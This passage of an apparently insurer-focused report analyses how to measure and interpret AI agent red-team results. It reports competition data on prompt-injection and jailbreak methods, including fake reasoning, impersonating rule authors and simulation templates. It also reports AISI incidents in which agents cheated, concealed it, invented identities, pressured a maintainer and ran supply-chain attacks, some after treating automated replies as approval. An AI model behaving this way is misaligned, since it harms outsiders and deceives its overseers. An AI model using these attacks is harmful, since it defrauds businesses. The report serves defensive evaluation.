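That accuracy may not carry over to agents, because Feng and colleagues tested jailbreaks on two chat models. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes that success over repeated attempts follows a clean law of this type. The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, a method that randomly alters letters did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. An underwriter can reasonably use a success rate for the number of attempts tested, but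 should treat a rate for any larger number as a forecast.

### What zero failures proves

Suppose none of the 1,000 emails works. The true success rate could still be above zero, because a weak agent can resist them all by chance. If each email had a 1% chance of working, all 1,000 would fail in only about one in 23,000 such tests, so the tester can rule that rate out. She can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because all 1,000 would then fail 37% of the time.

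The 95% upper bound is usually defined as the attack success rate, p, at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time. For n independent trials, that is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials give a bound of 0.3%. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs had 5,835 certification tests, which would give a bound of about 0.05% if they were all independent and clean.

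The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a browser test in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If these are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will meet, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/129, or 2.3% of scenarios. That is a good result, but showing that the problem is solved would take a much larger test.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that critics dismiss results with no failures too quickly. An agent that fails 1% of tests has only a 0.5% chance of passing 520 in a row, so passing them all is good evidence against a failure rate that high. But an agent that fails one test in a thousand has a 59% chance of passing all 520. Bringing that chance below 5% takes almost 3,000 independent tests, and rarer failures require proportionately more.

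Comparing two agents takes still more tests. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 tests of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate. An insurer with 500 tests from each of two shops could easily charge the safer shop a higher premium.

Even when the bound on the success rate is low, the risk depends on the number of attacks. If each attempt has a 0.05% chance of success, someone who sends 2,000 independent emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

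### A thousand tests that count as ninety-five

The bound of 3/n requires independent trials, and the tester's 1,000 emails are not independent. If the agent checks receipts against the order database, all twenty wordings of the forged receipt may fail for the same reason, so the attempts after the first few add little evidence.

Statisticians describe this with a within-group correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if the result of one wording says nothing about the others, and 1 if all twenty succeed or fail together. The correction is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). For groups of m tests, it is

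1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With twenty wordings per idea and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. Dividing 1,000 by 10.5 gives about 95, so the 1,000 emails carry roughly as much information as 95 independent ones. Putting 95 into the zero-failure formula raises the bound from 0.3% to about 3%.

The 3% is rough. Kaur warns that the design effect was meant for the margin of error around an average, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets each idea have its own success rate. For this example, that model gives about 1.7%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the wordings were perfectly correlated, each idea would count as a single trial. Fifty clean trials give about 6%. All three figures are far above 0.3%.

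The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but large effects do occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a paper on when language models name individuals in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.26 in groups of twenty, so its 2,400 answers were only as informative as 407 independent ones. If no attacks succeed in a test, the tester can't see whether successes cluster. She has to use the correlation from a similar test in which some attacks succeeded, or assume a high one to be safe.

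She can do more about it when she designs the test. If she had written 500 ideas with two wordings each, the same correlation would have given her the equivalent of 667 independent tests and a bound of about 0.45%. New ideas take more work than new wordings, so large test sets often consist mainly of rewordings.

The problem is worse with human red teams. An expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on what the last one revealed, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the attempts all depend on one person's line of thought. A second trial would need another expert to start over without knowing anything about the first one's work.

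A single trial can still be strong evidence if the expert is good. Suppose a team breaks weak agents in 90% of campaigns and strong agents in 10%. If it fails to break the refund agent, the odds that the agent is strong rise ninefold. They would rise by only half if the team broke weak agents just as often but strong ones in 85% of campaigns. Kaur therefore recommends trying the team on a system with a known weakness. For the shop, that could be a copy of the refund agent with the date check removed. If the team can't break the copy either, its failure against the real agent is poor evidence of safety.

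### Attacks that nobody tried

Even a tight bound applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. If all 1,000 emails carry their planted text in the body and no attack succeeds, the result gives no bound for text planted in attachments. No calculation can supply one, because attacks through attachments had no chance of being in the sample.

In CAISI's experiments, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks reached 81%. More runs of the existing attack would have reduced the uncertainty around its 11% rate without moving it closer to 81%. Researchers have had similar success using adaptive attacks against published defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

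On his weblog, software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an email agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it reveal a secret. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.05%. Willison takes the result as a sign that AI companies have made prompt injection much harder, but he still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because a future attacker could use a method that those attempts didn't include.

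It is hard to check how well a set of attacks represents real ones, because the useful comparison would be with real attackers' messages, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user messages and found little resemblance, which is to be expected because the user messages were mostly ordinary.

Comparisons between models also depend on where the attacks came from. After the competition, the organisers collected 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model and tried them on every model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded in 8.5% of attempts during the competition, but 45% of the collected attacks worked on it. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from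 Alibaba, succeeded on Opus.

Automated attackers can introduce a similar bias. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results from Shade, Gray Swan's attack program, but cautions against using them to compare models because Shade trained against Claude models. Another company's model might look safer partly because Shade had never trained against it.

### How graders and counting rules move the rate

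The measured rate also depends on the grader, whether that is a person, a program or a model. A grader can miss real successes and can flag failures as successes. If the true rate is a, the grader catches a share t of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, the expected measured rate is

t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on the refund agent succeed in 0.5% of attempts, and the grader catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 1% of the failed attempts. The measured rate will be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and most of the flagged attempts will be false alarms. A grader that disagrees with a person in three runs out of a hundred may be good enough when successful attacks are common, but its errors could outnumber the real successes when the true rate is 1%.

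A grader's mistakes can also make equally safe agents look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both fail half the time and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured attack success rate is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because the grader's mistakes are mostly misses on the first and mostly false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which graders often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

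Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely, because the k-attempt formula also applies to the grader's errors. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1% of failed attacks, independently each time, and the tester counts any flag in 100 attempts as a success. An agent that resists every attack will then appear broken 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a case in which the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

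Asking the same model to grade again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports tests in which ten ratings of one answer by the same model gave as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. The tester would learn more by checking the shop's pretend bank account or asking a person. Missed successes matter most when the test records no successful attacks. If the grader catches only half of the successes, the zero-failure bound doubles.

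The definition of success can affect the rate as much as the grader does. In the competition, most scenarios counted an attack only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts but met the other conditions in only about half of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%. A shop loses the money its agent pays an attacker whether or not the agent reports the payment, so the shop's insurer would want the 16% figure.

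The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The competition produced 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. But participants saw how the agent responded before choosing which attempts to submit for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The success rate among those was 12.8%. Both rates are correct, but the lower one counts every unjudged attempt as a failure.

Published results sometimes let readers calculate the attack success rate per prompt but not per answer. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful answer. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. A customer receives answers one at a time, but readers can't calculate the rate per answer from what Anthropic published.

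Discarding runs can distort the rate more than any of these choices. Suppose the sandbox crashes in 100 of the tester's 1,000 runs, and she finds 9 successes in the other 900 and reports a rate of 1%. The rate over all 1,000 runs could be anywhere from 0.9%, if none of the crashed runs would have succeeded, to 10.9%, if all of them would have. Crashes may well be more common in runs where the agent started to obey the attacker, since unusual tool calls are the most likely to break a simulated payment system. She should repeat the crashed runs, or at least report how many there were and when in the run they crashed.

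### The figures to quote with a rate

A rate also needs a description of the system tested, because the same model can give very different results in different systems. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in coding work on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. For the test at the start of this section, which had six successes, the tester could give the insurer the following figures. Those not given earlier are also invented.

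| What to state | The refund agent |
|---|---|
| Successes and attempts, as whole numbers | 6 of 1,000 emails |
| What counts as a success | A payment that breaks the shop's refund rules |
| Scenarios broken, and tries allowed | 2 of 50, within 20 tries each |
| How the tests are related | 20 wordings of each of 50 ideas; all successes came from two ideas |
| 95% upper bound | 12% of scenarios, if the 50 are a fair sample |
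| Grader's errors | 1 missed success and no false alarms in 200 runs checked by hand |
| Runs discarded | 14 crashed; all repeated |
| Where the attacks came from | 30 ideas from a public library, 20 written for this agent |
| Strength of the tester | Broke a deliberately weakened copy in 4 of 5 separate campaigns |
| System tested | Model version and date, with payment checks switched on |

The textbook method for calculating a margin of error fails on small or grouped tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated grouped questions and found that only a statistical model that allowed for the grouping gave reliable ranges at every sample size. The 12% in the table avoids the grouping problem by counting scenarios instead of emails. Treating all 1,000 emails as independent would have given an upper bound of 1.2% per attempt.

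Few published tests include even the first row. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the nine reported how closely related the tests were.

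## How well do current agents resist attack?

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran two public competitions in which hundreds of people competed for prizes by trying to break AI agents. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge took place in spring 2025, and the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people attacked 13 models, followed late that year. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores are out of date, but the competitions are still good evidence of how attacks carry over from one model to another. For newer models, most of the figures come from developers testing their own products.

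### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Almost 2,000 people competed in the Challenge for $171,800 in prizes between 8 March and 6 April 2025. They attacked agents running on 22 language models, some not yet released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the organisers' 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a goal for the attacker. The attacker had to make the agent leak confidential information, adopt an objective that conflicted with its rules, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. AI judges first assessed each claimed success, and human experts could review disputed verdicts.

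The participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or roughly one in 29. Every model broke its rules at least once in every scenario.

Attackers succeeded far more often by planting text in something the agent read than by chatting with it. When they wanted a prohibited action, such as an unauthorised payment, planted text worked 36.8% of the time and chat worked 4.2% of the time. Across all goals, the rates were 27.1% and 5.7%. These rates are well above one in 29, probably because the organisers divided successes by user sessions and not by individual attempts. Some of the gap between planted text and chat may also be due to people choosing different scenarios for each method. Even so, a tester with only a few days for the refund agent would do better to spend most of them on its mailbox than on its chat window.

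The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the Challenge. With one attack per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most models had broken their rules in nearly all scenarios. All the attacks had already worked on some model, so these results apply to an attacker who starts with a large collection of proven techniques, and someone inventing attacks from scratch would need more tries.

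This collection became the private benchmark ART. In August 2026 TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported that a newer benchmark had replaced ART because hardly any of its attacks still worked on Anthropic's Claude models. The 2025 rates would therefore give an underwriter a badly outdated picture of today's best agents. But agents may have improved less against new attacks, because developers have had more than a year to learn from the ones in ART.

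### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Arena covered only indirect injection. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% of attempts overall, close to the 3.4% that the Challenge's totals imply. The similar rates don't show that agents made no progress in between, because Arena attackers usually had to make the agent take an action and also hide it, and they faced different models in different scenarios.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used tools such as email or shop software, as the refund agent does, compared with 3.1% against agents that operated a computer through its screen and 2.5% against coding agents. The organisers suggest that the coding scenarios, which they adapted from real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training. Some models were weakest at a different kind of work. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 16.2% of attempts on computer use and 8.9%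 on tool use, so a shop that tested it only with tools would have missed its worst weakness.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes the rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. A stranger emailing the refund agent would have to work out both. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who can follow up, such as a thief who reads the shop's reply and sends another email, because participants could plant only one piece of text.

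The attackers also showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to exploit. Successes against each model, including the hardest to break, rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts until the competition closed. The rate would have slowed if each model had only a few flaws and the crowd had found most of them. Another three weeks would probably have produced many more successes.

### How attacks spread between models

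In the Challenge, attacks that worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. The Arena's organisers examined this further using 2,679 successful attacks. Only 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL and 51% on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. This comparison makes Opus look more resistant than it is, because only 44 of the attacks came from people who had beaten Opus, and most of the rest came from people who had beaten weaker models.

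Attacks found on a weak model rarely worked on a strong one. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they worked between 1% and 5% of the time. The few attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked well on all the models. The organisers think these attacks exploit something basic about how language models follow instructions, and that weak models are also vulnerable to simpler tricks that stronger models have learned to resist.

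The same attack can work in many scenarios and on many models with little change. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation under the attacker's control. They succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The Challenge had produced a similar template, in which the attacker only needed to change the harmful request. It succeeded in 45% to 58% of the scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on a model from Cohere and another from Meta.

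Insurers face accumulation risk, which is the chance that one cause will produce losses for many policyholders at once. An insurer might try to limit it by covering shops whose agents use models from several companies. The transfer results suggest this would help less than it seems to, because an attack that beats the strongest model is likely to work on many of the others. It would still help somewhat, since even those attacks failed between 19% and 56% of the time on the other models. Even on the Claude and GPT models they had first beaten, many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them, though at least half worked again. An attacker would also have to adapt the template to each shop and get past its payment checks.

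### Does a more capable model resist better?

Both competitions tested whether more capable models are also safer by comparing attackers' success rates with the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the Arena, more capable models were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, but with so few models this could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science questions, but attackers beat Gemini in 8.5% of attempts and Kimi in 4.8%.

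The Challenge had found much the same. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed considerably in how well they resisted attack. GPT-4.5, which the organisers estimate is about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to break. Capability may be a better guide within a single company's range. In the Arena, attacks on Anthropic's three models succeeded in 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% of attempts, from the least to the most capable model. The organisers conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than raw capability. Science or coding scores are therefore a poor substitute for an attack test when an underwriter compares applicants.

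Extended reasoning, where the model works through a problem before it answers, doesn't have a consistent effect either. Attacks from the Arena's collection worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with reasoning on and 35% with it off. In the Challenge, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly harder to attack but made almost no difference to o3-mini. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. If the shop switches reasoning on or off, it has to repeat the attack tests.

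### What developers report about newer models

Most of the published figures are for Claude models, because Anthropic publishes more detail on prompt injection than OpenAI did for GPT-5.5. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September 2026, reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test. The detailed results for Opus 5 come from its own system card, and Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes that card's comparison with other companies' models. VentureBeat gives the figures for the older Opus 4.6, and OpenAI gives those for GPT-6 Astra. The table also includes the Arena's test of Gemini 3 Pro, which was done by Gray Swan, not Google.

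| Model | Attack and surface | Attempts and safeguards | Result | Who tested or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Injection | Several tests | As good as Opus 5 or better on each | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection in coding, tools and screen use | 1 attempt; up to 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% succeeded | Anthropic, on a benchmark built with Gray Swan and government institutes |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 16.5% succeeded | Anthropic |
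| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same benchmark | Up to 15 attempts | 20.0% succeeded | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Injection in a browser | 129 scenarios, in Anthropic's own software | None succeeded | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Injection in a browser | Rate per attempt, reasoning on | 31.5% with safeguards off; 0.5% with them on | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Injection through a graphical interface | Up to 200 attempts, reasoning on | 78.6% with safeguards off; 57.1% with them on | Anthropic |
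| Gemini 3 Pro | Injection in tools, coding and screen use | 2,679 attacks that had beaten other models | 16% succeeded | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks seeking help with hacking | OpenAI's own set of tests | 91.5% refused | OpenAI |

Only the results for Opus 5, Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol on the joint benchmark are directly comparable. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work widely. On this benchmark, an attacker with 15 tries was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5.

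That ratio may overstate Anthropic's lead. Anthropic helped build the benchmark on which its own model came first. After the Arena, Gray Swan also gave the participating developers the attacks that had worked on their models, so they could have trained against similar ones. But OpenAI took part too and would have received its own models' data, so this access doesn't explain the gap. Anthropic's lead is also supported by the Arena's results, where participants didn't know which model they were attacking and all three Claude models were among the hardest to break. Claude models probably do resist planted instructions better than most, but the tenfold difference might not hold for a set of attacks that Anthropic had no part in choosing.

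Comparisons over time are easier when the test stays the same. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, in 2.0%. OpenAI's results on the same benchmark barely changed between GPT-5.5, at 20.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is the most capable GPT-5.6 model and the others resisted attacks less well, so a shop that chose a cheaper one could not rely on Sol's result. Google improved more, with the Arena's collection of attacks succeeding 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro.

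A safer model can score worse than its predecessor if the test has become harder. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards 8.0% of the time. In later tests, they succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 31.5% of the time. The increase is more likely due to a stronger attacker than a weaker model, because the later tests also covered the older Sonnet 4.6, which failed 50.7% of the time. An insurer that compared the 8.0% on last year's application with this year's 31.5% could raise the premium for a shop that had become safer.

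OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against a different danger, the use of jailbreaks to get prohibited help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Based on its own tests and those of outside testers, OpenAI says that Astra also resists jailbreaks better over long tasks. These results matter to an insurer worried about customers using an agent to break into other companies' systems, but they don't show how often Astra would obey instructions hidden in a receipt.

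For the older GPT-5.5, OpenAI did report on injection, but VentureBeat notes that it tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. OpenAI also reported a score in which higher is better, the reverse of an attack success rate, so an underwriter who compared the two companies' figures directly would get the comparison backwards. And a good score against known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, as CAISI's red team showed with an older Claude model.

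A model can also improve against one type of attack while getting worse against another. Opus 5.5 is at least as good as its predecessor at ignoring instructions planted by a stranger. But in Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests, run without the company's production safeguards, it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other Claude model tested. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which may result from the same change. The refund agent's insurer would care mostly about planted instructions, but an insurer covering a coding agent that anyone can sign up to use would have to care about both planted instructions and malicious users.

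Anthropic relies partly on safety filters outside the model to stop such users. It temporarily gave the cyber filters for Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin while it worked to make them block fewer harmless requests, and it reports finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For the more powerful Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, the filters block about 55% fewer requests than those on Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust. If so, its customers get fewer false alarms with no loss of safety, but an insurer would want an outside team to check the company's claim.

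### Talking an agent into a bad sale

The Challenge included several agents in jobs where a human employee might face a con artist. One was a shopping agent that had information that its customer was 14 and could not legally buy a gun. Attackers got it to buy one anyway, even when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models in the competition. Some added an exception to the agent's rules while posing as the people who wrote them. Others made it appear that a new session had begun in which the purchase was allowed.

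Both are forms of social engineering. In another method, the attacker wrote a passage that looked like the agent's own reasoning and concluded that the purchase was fine. The agent then acted as if it had reached that conclusion itself. This method has no human equivalent, because a shop assistant may believe a caller's lie about who they are but won't mistake the caller's words for her own thoughts. Fraud training designed for staff is therefore an incomplete guide to testing an agent.

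Another agent sold insulin for a pharmaceutical company. Its instructions set a legal maximum price of $35 a vial, and the attacker tried to make it sell at least 1,250 vials for $350 or more each. Such a sale would overcharge the buyer by at least $393,750. Every model in the Challenge failed repeatedly in every scenario, so none could be trusted to enforce the price limit alone. As with the refund limit, a check in the sales software would have blocked the sale even if the attacker had fooled the agent.

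The Arena gives a rough idea of how well pressure works. Its organisers used a language model to label the strategies in each attack. Attacks that told the agent to stop thinking critically or ignore its doubts succeeded 4.1% of the time, and those that promised rewards or threatened punishment succeeded 4.0% of the time. Attacks that used fake reasoning succeeded most often, at 4.3%. These rates are only about one percentage point above the overall rate of 3.2%. This small difference gives little reason to think that pressure works much better than other methods, although the organisers call it effective.

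The comparison is also crude. The average attack combined about four strategies, so an attack that used a threat may have succeeded more because of something else in the same message. A few prolific participants who liked one strategy could have shifted its success rate. Most of the models had extended reasoning switched off, so nobody knows whether fake reasoning would work as well on a model with it switched on. These figures can help a tester choose what to try on the refund agent, but they don't give an underwriter the probability that someone posing as a finance director would succeed, because the Arena's attackers had only one message and a skilled fraudster may take weeks to build trust.

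### How much depends on the system around the model?

Anthropic's tests of Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a web browser, allow a direct comparison between changing the model and changing its safeguards. The company used an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. It tested four models, each without safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones.

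| Model | No safeguards | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Without safeguards, moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 cut the attack success rate by about two-fifths. Adding the improved safeguards to Sonnet 4.5 cut it by more than four-fifths. Haiku, the smallest and cheapest of the Claude 4.5 models, resisted attacks better with the improved safeguards than Opus did with the old ones, so an underwriter who knew only the models' names would have ranked these two combinations in the wrong order. The old safeguards hardly helped Opus or Haiku, so an applicant's statement that it has safeguards isn't enough.

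Safeguards can also fail against repeated attacks. When Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, safeguards reduced an attacker's chance of success within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, as VentureBeat reports.

An agent's task can affect how well it resists attack as much as its defences do. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes a competition in which teams submitted programs to attack or defend agents, all running on the same small open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b. Before judging the entries, the organisers ran their own attacker against their own defender for 50 rounds in each of 21 scenarios. The attacker won more than 70% of the rounds in seven scenarios and less than 20% in nine, including three in which it never won. The model and the defence were the same in every scenario,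 so the differences came from the tasks and what the attacker had to achieve in each. A good result for an agent that summarises web pages therefore doesn't show that an agent that pays refunds would do as well, even if both use the same model.

A business that builds its own agent may also lose protections that come with the developer's product. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic supplies safety instructions, than through its programming interface without them. The refund agent would use the programming interface, so the shop would have to write and test its own safety instructions. Anthropic also sells the same underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations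 can apply for Mythos.

The best models have improved enough that the choice between them matters. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5 would probably make an agent harder to hijack, but not immune. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Because one attack template could beat so many different models, the Arena's organisers recommend building systems that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding its next step.

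A simple check in the payment software might protect the shop more than a better model would. Suppose a thief sends the refund agent 500 emails asking for $200 refunds on orders that are too old, and each succeeds at the benchmark's rate for a single attempt. The shop would expect to lose $500 with Opus 4.8, at 0.5%, and $200 with Opus 5, at 0.2%. If the payment software checked each order's date and refused refunds on old orders, the shop would lose nothing with either model, even if the thief had found an attack that no benchmark contains.

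## Do agents stay within their authority when nobody attacks them?

An AI agent can cause a loss without an attacker by using access its owner gave it to do something the owner never allowed. The refund agent does this when it splits a $380 refund in two to stay under its limit and pays both parts through the shop's own payment tool. A filter for malicious text would not catch this, because nobody planted an instruction, and neither would a fraud check on the customer, who is honest.

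An insurer has to estimate losses from overstepping differently from losses from attacks, which depend on how many thieves try, a number the shop can't know in advance. Overstepping losses depend on how many jobs the agent does and how often a job gives it a reason to exceed its authority. The shop can estimate both from its own records.

Overstepping seems to be common, at least in tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that every model it had checked for cheating had tried to cheat. AISI defines cheating as any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The models did not reliably disclose the cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. An insurer investigating a claim therefore can't rely on the agent's own explanation.

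### Ten runs out of 122

A week later, AISI discovered that some agents had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that compared two simulated computer networks by having agents running on seven models try to solve a hacking challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block hacking. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

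The worst case involved an open-source project, which is software that anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent wanted the project to accept harmful code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

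The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Agents overstepped in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), and none of the 44 with the other five models. The Mythos runs accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and the Sol run for the other two. But the nine Mythos runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The 21% is therefore a less reliable estimate than 43 independent runs would give.

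AISI thinks the agents were simply trying to finish the task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Such tasks can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. AISI says it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

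### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI designed its next test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), to measure this behaviour safely. Language models simulated the whole exercise, so nothing the agent did could affect a real system. AISI gave the agent a hacking evaluation to complete and again switched off the cyber classifiers. It then looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install.

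In UK AISI simulations, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI ran fewer tests on it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). Astra's methods resembled those of the agent in July. Astra created fake identities to submit its code, sometimes sent harmless contributions first, and in some runs argued against accurate security reviews.

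Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. The simulation always replied with an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated that message as approval, even after noting that no human had written it. At other times it reasoned that the attack was harmless, that the rules didn't prohibit it, or that it had run out of other options. The two older models never asked for permission, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

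A business could recreate this problem by accident if the refund agent asks a manager to approve a $900 refund on a Saturday and gets an out-of-office reply. In Qu and colleagues' coding tests, the product that stopped to ask overstepped far less often than the other. But asking can help only if the agent has to wait for a real answer, so the shop's payment software should refuse the refund unless a member of staff has recorded an approval in a place the agent can't write to.

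AISI also took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). That is a big improvement from a change of wording that a shop can make in an afternoon. It doesn't remove the risk, though. An agent with an independent 8% chance of overstepping each time would have about a 98% chance of doing so at least once in fifty similar situations.

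Clearer instructions completely stopped agents from overstepping their authority in Qu and colleagues' tests. But those tests used ordinary coding jobs, whereas AISI had picked the scenarios where Astra behaved worst. An underwriter might reasonably give some credit for clear instructions and much more for a limit that the software enforces.

### What the tests mean for an ordinary business

Neither rate estimates how often a business's agent would exceed its authority. Hacking exercises reward an agent for finding routes that others have missed, and AISI chose the scenarios for Astra because models had already misbehaved in similar ones. AISI says that the July settings don't reflect how developers release models to the public, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The refund agent has no tool for writing code or opening accounts on other companies' websites,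 so it couldn't carry out a supply-chain attack even if its model attempted one.

The missing classifiers block hacking, which doesn't include splitting a refund. Even with all of them switched on, the refund agent could still pay $380 in two parts or refund an entire batch of kettles. A more important difference from AISI's tests is that the refund agent can always pass a difficult case to staff, which gives it a permitted way to finish. If the shop removed this option to save on wages, its agent would work under conditions closer to those in the tests.

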